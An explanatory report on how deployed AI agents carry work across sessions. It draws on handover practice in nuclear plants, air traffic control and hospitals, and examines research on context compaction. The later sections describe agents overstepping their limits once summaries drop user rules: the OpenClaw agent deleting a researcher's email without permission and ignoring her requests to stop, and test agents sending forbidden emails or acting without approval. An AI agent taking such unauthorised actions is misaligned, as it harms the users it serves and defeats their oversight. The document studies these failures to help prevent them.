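# Session continuity, provenance and accountability as engineering requirements for deployed AI systems

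## The four properties and the parts of an AI deployment

Hospitals, control rooms, drug factories, airlines and banks depend on work that passes from one person to another. A nurse takes over another nurse's patients at the change of shift, and a credit officer decides on a file that colleagues put together over several weeks. Over decades, these organisations have built up rules for how people hand work over, what they write down, who checks it and who signs. AI systems now do some of this work, but most of the people who wrote the rules had human staff in mind. Agents raise the hardest questions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, for instance by querying a database or sending an email.

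The rules are based on four properties that the work should have. Continuity means that work, commitments and constraints survive a change of session, model or operator. A session is one continuous run of work with a shared history, roughly equivalent to a person's shift. If the day nurse promised the family a call before any change of medication, the night nurse makes the call. Traceability means that someone can follow a result back through its provenance, the record of its sources, the equipment or software that produced it, and the steps in between. Fidelity means that a piece of work preserves or correctly reports what went into it, so a discharge summary has fidelity if its doses match those on the chart. Clear responsibility means that a named person or organisation authorised each action and has to answer for it.

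Each property can fail while the others hold. For example, a report can cite the right page of a real document but misstate the figure on it, and a handover can pass on all the information without putting anyone in charge.

The list of four properties is a way of organising the subject, and no single law or standard contains it. Other authors divide the subject differently. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. This scheme is more detailed on traceability and responsibility, but it has no separate category for whether the agent read a document correctly or whether a promise made one week still held the next.

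### How a property becomes mandatory

Law is the most direct route. Under *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), a drug counts as adulterated if its maker broke any of the manufacturing rules, and both the drug and the person responsible are subject to regulatory action. Tablets that pass every chemical test can still count as adulterated because a required step or record is missing, which is a good reason for the factory itself to reject the batch. The same regulations define a lot number as a combination of letters, numbers or symbols from which someone can determine "the complete history" of a batch, from manufacture to distribution.

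Aviation has a similar requirement. Under the eCFR's *Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration*, nobody may operate an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service and the required entry is in the maintenance record. Even a correctly repaired aircraft may not fly if that entry is missing. The eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* requires each person who did the work to make the entry.

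A record that nobody can trust has much the same effect as a missing one. AOG Technics, a British trader in aircraft parts, sold over 60,000 engine parts worth £6.9 million between January 2019 and July 2023, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Thousands were second-hand, with forged papers that gave a false origin and status, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*. After the case emerged in June 2023, the British, European and American aviation authorities issued safety alerts that effectively grounded Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s with AOG parts in them. Coyle (2026), in *AOG Technics director jailed for 56 months over aircraft parts fraud*, reports an estimated cost to the airline industry of at least $50 million, several times what the parts had sold for. Some of those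 parts may have been sound, but airlines could not tell which because the papers were forged.

A regulator can also attach conditions to a licence. A bank or nuclear plant that ignores the record-keeping conditions of its licence risks a fine or, in the worst case, losing the licence.

Certification happens before a product reaches the market. The EU's AI Act uses it for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether such a system fulfils the Act's requirements. Professional standards bind the individual more than the firm, since a nurse or an accountant who doesn't keep proper records may have to explain that to a professional body that can end their career.

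A lender can also agree by contract with its AI supplier that logs will stay available for seven years, or that the model will not change without notice. Usually only the parties to the contract can enforce such a clause, which excludes the lender's customer. Still, contract is the only route a lender can take without waiting for a legislature or a regulator.

### The parts of a deployment

The model is the central part of a deployed AI system, but it does little on its own. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output, where the context may include text, images or video. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at one time. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the input, the output and the reasoning the model generates all count towards that limit. Text beyond the limit may be cut off.

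The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. A tool call is a structured request by the model, such as a request to send an email, which the harness then carries out. Authors disagree about where the harness ends. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions:

- a loop in which reasoning, action and observation alternate;
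- an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself;
- active management of what enters and leaves the context;
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

The last condition guards against a common failure, in which an agent reports a success that never happened and nothing checks the claim. Macedo treats memory that survives across sessions as a useful extra, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats long-term memory as a regular function of the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also includes the choice of model in the harness, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. This broadest definition is the most useful for tracing a result, because under it a new model version counts as a change to the system that somebody can log like any other.

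The memory store is where the harness keeps what should outlast a session. It can be simple. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists text files, append-only structured notes, and small databases as options.

The store matters because a model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, with the developer sending the full conversation history in each request. OpenAI likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". When a chatbot appears to remember the previous message, the software has sent that message again. Google's *Manage application history* makes the developer responsible for storing the history, selecting the relevant parts for each call, and pruning more heavily when the total approaches the limit.

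The model receives only what the harness includes in each call, so an agent that "forgot" an instruction may not have been sent it again. The model also cannot confirm from its input what it wrote earlier, because a past reply in the history may not be its own. Anthropic, for example, allows developers to steer a conversation by writing earlier replies themselves and placing them in the history as if Claude had produced them.

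Both companies can also store the conversation for the developer. Anthropic's message threads, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request, and the company deletes them within an hour of their last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a developer can attach them to a conversation object that doesn't have the 30-day limit. An organisation that expects questions about a conversation a year or two later has to choose storage that keeps records that long.

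An AI deployment also includes people and firms. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. One company can be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A lender that builds an agent around a purchased model and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that agent, while the model has a separate provider.

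Outsourcing can make it harder to identify the provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control over a contractor makes the client a provider under the words "have an AI system developed". The harness can also come from a supplier, which may then hold part of the record. Anthropic, for example, sells a ready-made harness that runs in managed infrastructure. Article 3 does not define "user", which ordinarily means the person who gives the agent instructions or receives its answers, such as a loan officer.

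### A loan application over three weeks

The examples here all come from one invented case. A lender uses an agent to handle loan applications, and a self-employed electrician applies. On day 1, she uploads her bank statements and tax return. A credit officer gives the agent a standing constraint, which is a rule given once that should apply to all later work: send no refusal until I have approved it. On day 4, in a second session, the agent writes to tell the applicant that she has until day 18 to send a corrected tax return.

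By day 10 the history has grown so long that the harness replaces the older part with a summary (engineers call this compaction). On day 12 the model's provider replaces the model with a newer version. On day 16 the applicant sends her corrected return, which shows a yearly income of €38,000. On day 21 she receives a refusal letter that gives her income as €31,000, below the lender's minimum of €35,000.

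The applicant, or an inspector who takes up her complaint, would have a question for each property.

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Did the officer's rule and the promise about the corrected return still hold on day 21, after the summary and the change of model? |
| Traceability | Which documents, which model version and which settings produced the figure of €31,000? |
| Fidelity | Does that figure agree with the document the agent took it from? |
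| Clear responsibility | Who approved the refusal, on whose authority did the agent send it, and who answers to the applicant? |

Asking the agent these questions would not help much. A model asked "why did you refuse this application?" on day 40 writes a new answer from whatever the harness supplies that day. The answer may sound like a recollection, but it is only as reliable as the stored record. If the lender had relied on OpenAI's 30-day default, the responses from day 1 would have expired about ten days after the refusal.

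*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case, also made-up, in which a bank's assistant steers a mortgage customer towards a product that the underwriters later find unsuitable. The reviewers need to know which model version was live in that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. The bank's assistant answers questions, while human loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. The electrician's agent carries the file from one session to the next and writes the letters, so her inspector also has to find out what happened between the sessions.

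### Accountability, auditability and observability

The loan shows why these three words, which people often use interchangeably, should be kept distinct. Observability means that engineers can watch the system run. On day 21, a dashboard at the lender might show that the agent called its email tool, that the call succeeded and how long it took, which is enough for an engineer checking whether the system is up.

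Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy records for someone else to reconstruct what it did. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the agent obeyed the rule about refusals, but the lender's log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues allow three results for such a check: the record shows that the system complied, shows that it violated the rule, or leaves the matter undecidable. If the log lacks a field, every rule that needs that field is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The lender therefore cannot answer the inspector's question, even though its system is highly observable.

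Accountability means that someone has to answer for what happened. Ojewale and colleagues list what this takes: identifiable actors, some mechanism for questioning them (an internal review, a regulator, a court), the possibility of consequences, and records to support all of this. A log that names the officer who approved the refusal doesn't make that officer accountable if the lender has no complaints process and no regulator ever checks.

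Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by definition, because they define accountability as the ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility for violations, both of which require evidence. Under the drug rules in the eCFR, however, failing to follow a required procedure is itself the offence, and the person responsible faces action whether or not anyone can work out what went into the batch. If lending rules worked the same way, the electrician could win her complaint over the missing records without ever learning whether the agent had ignored her corrected return.

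## Handing work over from one session to the next

Agents hand over work more often than people do. In the loan case, work on the file passes to a new session on day 4, continues from a summary on day 10 and passes to a new model version on day 12. Control rooms and hospitals have had detailed handover rules for decades, and we can judge an agent's handovers by the same rules.

### Nuclear plants and air traffic control

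After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a formal shift-turnover procedure compulsory, in a list of post-accident requirements called NUREG-0737. By March 1980 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric already had such a procedure, *Relieving the Watch (Shift Turnover)* (1980), which cites the report of the Commission's own task force on the accident. The outgoing and incoming control room operators complete and sign a checklist, as does the incoming shift supervisor. At a minimum it covers:

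- whether the critical plant readings are within their limits, with the limits printed on the checklist itself;
- whether the systems that prevent or contain an accident are available and correctly set, according to the control console;
- which systems are running in a degraded state that the plant's rules allow only for a limited time, and how long they have been in it.

The entry on degraded systems records facts that the plant's present state doesn't show. A pump that is allowed to stay out of service for three days looks the same on the third day as on the first, so an operator who only reads the instruments can't tell that time is nearly up.

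The outgoing operator may not leave until he has signed his log and given a full report, which includes tests in progress, equipment out of service, work planned for the coming shift and any bypassed safety features. The incoming operator may not take over until he is "fully aware" of the station's condition. As soon as practical after that, he reads the log entries since his last shift (or from the last five days, after a long absence) and initials the log near the previous operator's signature. If the outgoing operator has good reason to think his replacement is unfit for work, he reports it and stays at his station until someone has settled the matter. The utility must also have a way to evaluate whether its turnovers work, such as independent checks of how the plant's systems are set.

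Air traffic controllers have less time, because the aircraft keep moving while they talk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it uses a fixed procedure because controllers brief each other in different ways, they often forget things, and major problems follow when they rely heavily on memory. Under the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), the incoming controller starts alone, working through a checklist, reading the status displays, listening to the radio and matching the traffic she sees to the flight information. The outgoing controller waits until she says she is ready, then briefs her aloud on whatever the displays don't show, the traffic, and the communication status of every known aircraft. She asks questions until she understands the situation, then states that she has taken over, and her colleague notes the time.

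Before leaving, the outgoing controller goes through the checklist and notes again, tells the incoming controller about anything he left out, and watches for a while to see whether she needs help. They share equal responsibility for the briefing. The FAA requires him to give a complete and accurate one and her to make sure that she gets it. A change to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), in force since 9 July 2026, requires controllers to keep the checklist on display through every phase of the briefing.

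### Hospital handoff and I-PASS

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hospital handoff as a transfer of both information and accountability between two health professionals. The night shift is a hard case, since the doctor on duty has more patients, doesn't know most of them, and has fewer senior colleagues to ask. In the United States, the body that accredits medical training requires paediatric residency programmes to ensure effective handoffs, according to *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*. (A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training.)

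Many hospitals use a scheme called I-PASS, after the initials of its five items:

- illness severity, or how sick the patient is;
- patient summary, which covers the events that led to admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan;
- action list, the tasks for the next shift;
- situation awareness and contingency planning, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does;
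- synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor puts what she has heard in her own words.

In a hospital handoff, the doctor taking over confirms receipt by restating the briefing, a step called "synthesis by receiver". Her colleague can then correct misunderstandings that a signature would not reveal.

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from a 2014 study by Starmer and colleagues, who introduced it at nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm to patients that better care would have avoided) by 30%. These are large effects for a change in communication, but the study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. The five items were also part of a larger package, so their own effect is hard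 to isolate. The doctors in the study were residents, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats it as an open question whether more experienced doctors would keep using the scheme.

The best-known difficulty with structured handoffs is keeping them up. One remedy is to build the structure into software. In a 2016 study cited in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, an electronic handoff tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality elements had improved and that better adherence to the format lasted through 18 months. It found no statistically significant change in clinical outcomes such as readmission within 30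 or 90 days. Readmissions depend on much besides handoffs, so the study could have missed a real benefit, but its results give reason not to treat a well-completed form as proof of safer care.

Estimates of the size of the problem also deserve some caution, because they measure quite different things. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* cites the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, for the finding that nearly 67% of communication errors relate to poor handoffs. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine* attributes 80% of serious medical errors to poor handoffs, along with two-thirds of "sentinel events", which are unplanned events that cause death or serious harm.

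### Four ways to carry an agent's state

The model retains no memory between sessions, so the harness has to carry the work from one to the next. Engineers do this in four main ways, and most agents combine several.

The simplest method is to send the whole history again with each call. The harness keeps every message, tool call and result, so nobody has to decide what to keep. This works well for short tasks. In long ones the model gets worse at using the text even when everything it needs is still there, an effect known as context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which accuracy dropped by 14% to 85%. A full history can also contradict itself. From day 16, the electrician's history holds two tax returns, and unless someone marks the older one as superseded, the model has to work out from context which one is current.

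Eventually some of the context has to be removed. Early harnesses followed simple rules, such as dropping the oldest messages or old tool results. Chen and colleagues call this brittle, because a detail that looks incidental may matter many steps later. In the loan case, the oldest messages include the credit officer's rule about refusals.

Most recent agent frameworks use compaction instead, in which a model writes a summary while the agent waits. The model has to select what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need later. Compaction can also happen before the context window is full. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends it at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. An agent that works for weeks could go through many such handovers.

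About 90% of the compaction failures in the tests were omissions. In one, an agent looking for a first name shared by two people had partly verified "Tom". The summary listed only the other two candidates as awaiting verification, so the agent never went back to Tom, which was the right answer. In another, the agent had correctly identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named a different man, so the agent searched for him instead. The agent gets no error message in these cases, and its later steps are consistent with the summary, so they look reasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the original history.

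Chen and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the FAA's rule about staying on after the transfer. The agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime, checking that the summary preserves what the agent was trying to do and the facts it relied on. If something is missing, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it. In tests with two fairly small models on coding and web-browsing tasks, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction and cut running time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

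The method depends on errors showing up quickly. In the browsing tasks, all of them appeared within two steps of the compaction, and in the coding tasks 88% appeared within three. In office work, errors can take much longer to appear. The summary of day 10 has to preserve the promise that the electrician has until day 18, but the agent's next few steps on day 10 might consist of filing bank statements, so the judge would have no reason to look for the promise.

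A memory store with retrieval avoids the summary. The harness saves the history outside the context window, often in small pieces, and searches it when the agent needs something. The search usually matches by meaning. Software converts the query and each piece into lists of numbers, then returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. Nothing is lost in storage, but whoever or whatever writes the query now has to decide what matters at the time of reading. Chen and colleagues note that retrieval can go wrong when the store is noisy or holds many similar fragments. The electrician's two tax returns would be almost identical apart from the figures, so a search for "applicant's yearly income" could easily return the older one. An agent that searches only for income before it drafts a refusal may also never retrieve the officer's rule, even though the rule is in the store.

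Some memory systems instead keep a structured record with one current value per field and update it as the work goes on. This resolves the contradiction between the two returns only if the system makes the update. Otherwise, the record shows an old figure with no conflicting figure beside it to raise doubt. Overwriting also removes the evidence of earlier values unless the system keeps them with their dates.

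The method closest to a human handover is a progress note, a file that the agent writes at the end of one session and reads in the next. The agent decides what to include, perhaps following a template, and the harness either loads the file automatically or gives the model its location. The main advantage is that people can read it too. A credit officer can open the file on day 5, see that her rule about refusals is missing and add it.

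A note can become outdated, though, if the corrected return arrives through another channel and nobody updates the file. It can also be misleading about the source of a statement. "Refusal approved" might record the officer's decision or only the agent's own conclusion, and the agent in the next session cannot tell which unless the note gives a name and a date. Append-only notes, where new entries never replace old ones, help with both problems but make the file longer.

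### When the model itself changes

On day 12 the provider replaces the model, and the new model has only the written records in the file to work from. The lender's harness can specify the model by a general name, which the provider points to whichever version is current, or it can name one fixed version, which engineers call pinning. If it uses the general name, the lender may not notice the update, because the harness sends the same request on day 12 as on day 11 but a different model handles it.

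Pinning keeps a model available only until the provider retires that version. From then on, a harness that still requests it will usually get an error. Pinning does give the lender a date it can plan for. The lender should compare that date with how long its cases usually stay open, since any file still open then will pass to a different model anyway. A pin also covers only the model, so the harness's instructions and the software that searches the memory store can still change. If that software starts using a new model to turn text into numbers, the lender generally has to convert all the stored entries again before the search works properly.

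The nuclear procedure's rule about unfit replacements applies fairly well here. The old version should stay in service until the new one has passed its tests, and the lender can arrange this only while both are available. A sensible test is to take closed cases, stop them halfway, and give the new version exactly the summaries and notes it would inherit from the old one.

- Does the new model take the same next step as the old one, or a better one?
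- Does it hold back a refusal when the file contains no approval?
- Does it read the same income from the same tax return?
- Does it still call the email tool in the format that the harness expects?

The lender needs to run each version several times on each case to tell a real change from ordinary variation, because the same model can give different outputs on the same input.

The lender can also avoid the handover altogether by letting the old version finish the files it started and giving the new version only new applications. This is probably the better choice for loan files that close within weeks, as long as the old version's retirement date leaves enough time. It is less useful for work that goes on for years.

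### Tests of memory across sessions

Until recently, most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) revealed little about how well agents carry work across sessions. Some tested whether a model could recall facts from a long conversation, and others tested whether an agent could complete a task within one session. *MemoryArena*, released in February 2026, combines the two. Its human-written tasks have later parts that depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to learn from its actions and the feedback it gets, save what it learned, and use it in a later session. The tasks include navigating websites, planning around a person's preferences, searching for information that emerges gradually, and multi-step formal reasoning.

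Agents that scored close to the maximum on LoCoMo, an established test of memory for long conversations, performed poorly on *MemoryArena*. This makes sense because the questions in a recall test indicate what to look for, and an agent doing real work gets no such cue. If asked, the electrician's agent might correctly answer that a corrected return arrived on day 16, yet still take the income for its refusal letter from the old return.

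*Momento* (June 2026) similarly criticizes existing tests of web navigation, computer use, software engineering and office work for mostly taking place within a single session, when real deployments need context from earlier ones. Its test environments therefore persist from session to session, and the agent has to base its decisions on what happened before. It compares five models and includes how often their tool calls fail, which is useful because a wrong memory does most of its damage when the agent acts on it.

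Low scores on *MemoryArena* mean that a high score on a recall test is weak evidence that an agent can carry work across sessions. A lender that sees a high recall score in a supplier's brochure should ask for results on tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones. A carefully built loan agent, with a fixed template for its notes and a person who reads them, may do better than the *MemoryArena* scores suggest, because researchers have good reason to make a new benchmark hard.

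### An agent's progress note next to an I-PASS handoff

Suppose the agent ends its session on day 4 with this note: "Applicant is a self-employed electrician. Bank statements and tax return received. Income on this return is below the minimum. Applicant may send a corrected return until day 18. Next step: look for the return." The note is decent and accurate.

| I-PASS item | In the hospital | In the agent's note |
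|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Missing: nothing on how urgent the file is or how much harm a mistake would do |
| Patient summary | Events before admission, course in hospital, assessment, plan | Present: who the applicant is, which documents arrived, how the income compares with the minimum |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | Partly present: the return and its deadline, but not the officer's approval |
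| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might go wrong, and what to do then | Missing: no instruction for a return that changes the result, or for one that never comes |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the handoff | No counterpart: the next session starts work as soon as the note has loaded |

A template can fix most of the gaps. The lender could require a line on severity ("the applicant may lose the loan over a wrong refusal"), a list of standing rules with the name of the person who gave each one, and a line on what to do in each foreseeable event. For example, if a corrected return arrives, the next session should recalculate from that return only, and if none has come by day 18, it should ask the credit officer. The hospital study with the electronic tool suggests that fixed fields make people more consistent, and a harness can go further than a hospital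 by keeping a session open until every field is filled.

Synthesis by receiver takes more work because it needs a second party. In a hospital, the outgoing doctor is still in the room to hear a mistake, but an agent's previous session is over when the next one begins. The harness could still require the new session to list the open promises and standing rules before it gets access to the email tool, then compare that list with one the lender keeps separately. This would catch a rule missing from the note. It would not show that the agent will follow the rule, since the gap between LoCoMo and *MemoryArena* suggests that a model can state a fact correctly and then fail to use it. For the rule about refusals, the lender would do better to have the harness block the letter until the officer's approval is on file.

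## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent she ran on a Mac mini, had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that the routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She told the agent several times from her phone to stop, without success, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

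This explanation is Yue's own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single news report and also attributes the explanation to her. A lost instruction can't explain why the agent also ignored her messages telling it to stop, because she sent them after it had started deleting. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files, and in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she wonders whether she missed one.

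When the researcher later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This answer doesn't show that the original instruction was still in the agent's context, because her question had just repeated the rule.

### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public, summarises its history. The harness counts the tokens in the history. When the count passes a threshold somewhat below the context window, the harness sends the model the entire conversation with a fixed request for a summary. The model's answer then replaces the conversation.

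The request for a summary is usually short. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a configuration of the open-source agent OpenCode in which the request asks the model to cover what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, important technical decisions, and any user constraints that should persist.

After the history is summarised, the model's next input contains the system message (fixed instructions that the harness puts at the start of every call), the summary and an instruction to continue. It no longer contains the user's messages, the documents the agent read or its earlier reasoning, although the harness often stores a full transcript. Some harnesses try to remove less first. Claude Code, for example, shortens long tool outputs and asks for a summary only if that doesn't free enough space.

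In the loan case, the summary of day 10 might read: "Self-employed electrician, bank statements checked, income below minimum. Corrected return due by day 18. Then issue decision." Every statement in it is true, but it omits the officer's rule about refusals, and the model cannot tell from the text that anything is missing.

The next compaction starts from this summary, so it can't restore the rule. The harness could go back to the stored transcript every time, but that is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, each new summary would cost $13 at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes to write. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

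### How often rules disappear

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created Yue's request with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but was told to suggest deletions and not carry them out. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not give it permission to delete anything.

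In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it by deleting emails in 28 of those, a little over a third. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 sample rules in three kinds of long history: chat, work with tools, and online research. On average the summarisers kept 17% of the rules, but results varied widely. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. The study's design also partly explains the low average. To get chat histories of the right length, the researchers joined about 128 unrelated conversations and put the rule in the first message, which gave summarisers some reason to treat it as no longer in force. The research histories were continuous, though,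 and rules that software users had written into real requests were kept little more often, with no summariser keeping more than 28.6% of them.

In the tool-use histories, summarisers kept up to about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer when it was 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same size, so those of the longer histories had to cover ten times as much material in the same space.

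### What happens once a rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the consequences across more models. Each test is a single session that begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company's domain. The agent then does a long stretch of harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule if the agent carried it out. A program checks the agent's tool call, for instance the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's behaviour. Chen ran each of nine tasks three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

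No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When no rule had been stated, they took the forbidden action in 47%, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes after compaction, while GLM-5.1 never did. DeepSeek's rate was higher than its 37% without any rule, and Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it. But with 27 episodes in each condition, the difference is 16 episodes against 10, which could easily be chance.

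The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. A separate model judged whether each summary still contained it. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary dropped it. These counts include runs with text planted to disrupt the summary, but the pattern also held when Chen edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when he removed it from the summary and in none when he put it back. It also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the problem at that size.

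*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with five models on office and operations tasks. In one task, the agent prepares to roll back a faulty software release but must wait for the release owner's approval. The agents overstepped their authority in 87% of runs when given a summary that left out the limits on it, but never when given the full history or a summary that kept those limits.

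The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so that last figure measures how much a missing rule matters, not how often a real summariser would drop one. They also reused 200 of the 300 runs from earlier experiments and chose the four tasks with the highest violation rates. Across all ten tasks in the earlier experiment, the rate was 62%. The contrast with zero is still large enough to show that a summary is safe in these tasks if it keeps the rules.

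### Which rules are most at risk

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve ordinary business rules, such as buying nothing over $100 or writing only in English. The other four involve actions that many models refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the business rules and by 6 for the others. If a model loses the instruction not to disclose the number, its training can still prevent the disclosure. Training does not offer the same protection for "send no refusal until I have approved it", because sending refusals is a normal part of a lender's work and only this officer's instruction requires approval first.

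A company that tests its agent with obviously dangerous requests could therefore get a reassuring result while the agent is losing the company's own rules.

Where the rule appears in the history also matters. Chen gave three models the same business rules through four channels and measured how much compaction increased violations.

| Where the rule stood | Increase in violations after compaction |
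|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The zero for the system message is expected, because the harness left that message out of the compaction. The figure for memory entries is more useful because it shows that saving a rule in a memory store doesn't protect it if the harness loads the rule into the conversation once and then summarises it with everything else.

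### The model that writes the summary

In most harnesses, the same model does the work and writes the summary. Chen separated the two jobs for three models and ran each combination 15 times. The figures show how often the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

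GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When given a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in about half the runs. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranges from 33% to 93% depending on which model acts, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. A lender should test the summariser and agent together, and repeat the test if its harness switches to a cheaper summariser.

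Chen also deliberately kept the summaries short, which affects how far the 30% figure applies elsewhere. When he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. He defends tight limits as standard practice, but the figures he cites are for how soon harnesses compact the history, not how short they make the summary. A lender's harness that allows summaries of several pages should lose fewer rules from histories of the same length. Even at 300 words, about one summary in eight had lost the only rule in the session. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

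### Why task scores hardly change

Losing this much often doesn't make agents worse at their work. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported tests on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs from scratch, and training small language models. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest.

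The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did fall on the research papers, from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above to 0.38 at 160,000.

The summaries preserved the rules much less well than the scores. The programming task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth omitted about two. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist.

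Both findings make sense given where the information is stored. A coding agent saves its work in files, so if the summary leaves out what a function does, the agent can open the file and read it. The rule against using the internet appears only in the conversation, so if the summary leaves it out, the agent can't look it up. The score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts how many tests the finished program passes. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue. Prohibitions may be lost because an agent can continue without them.

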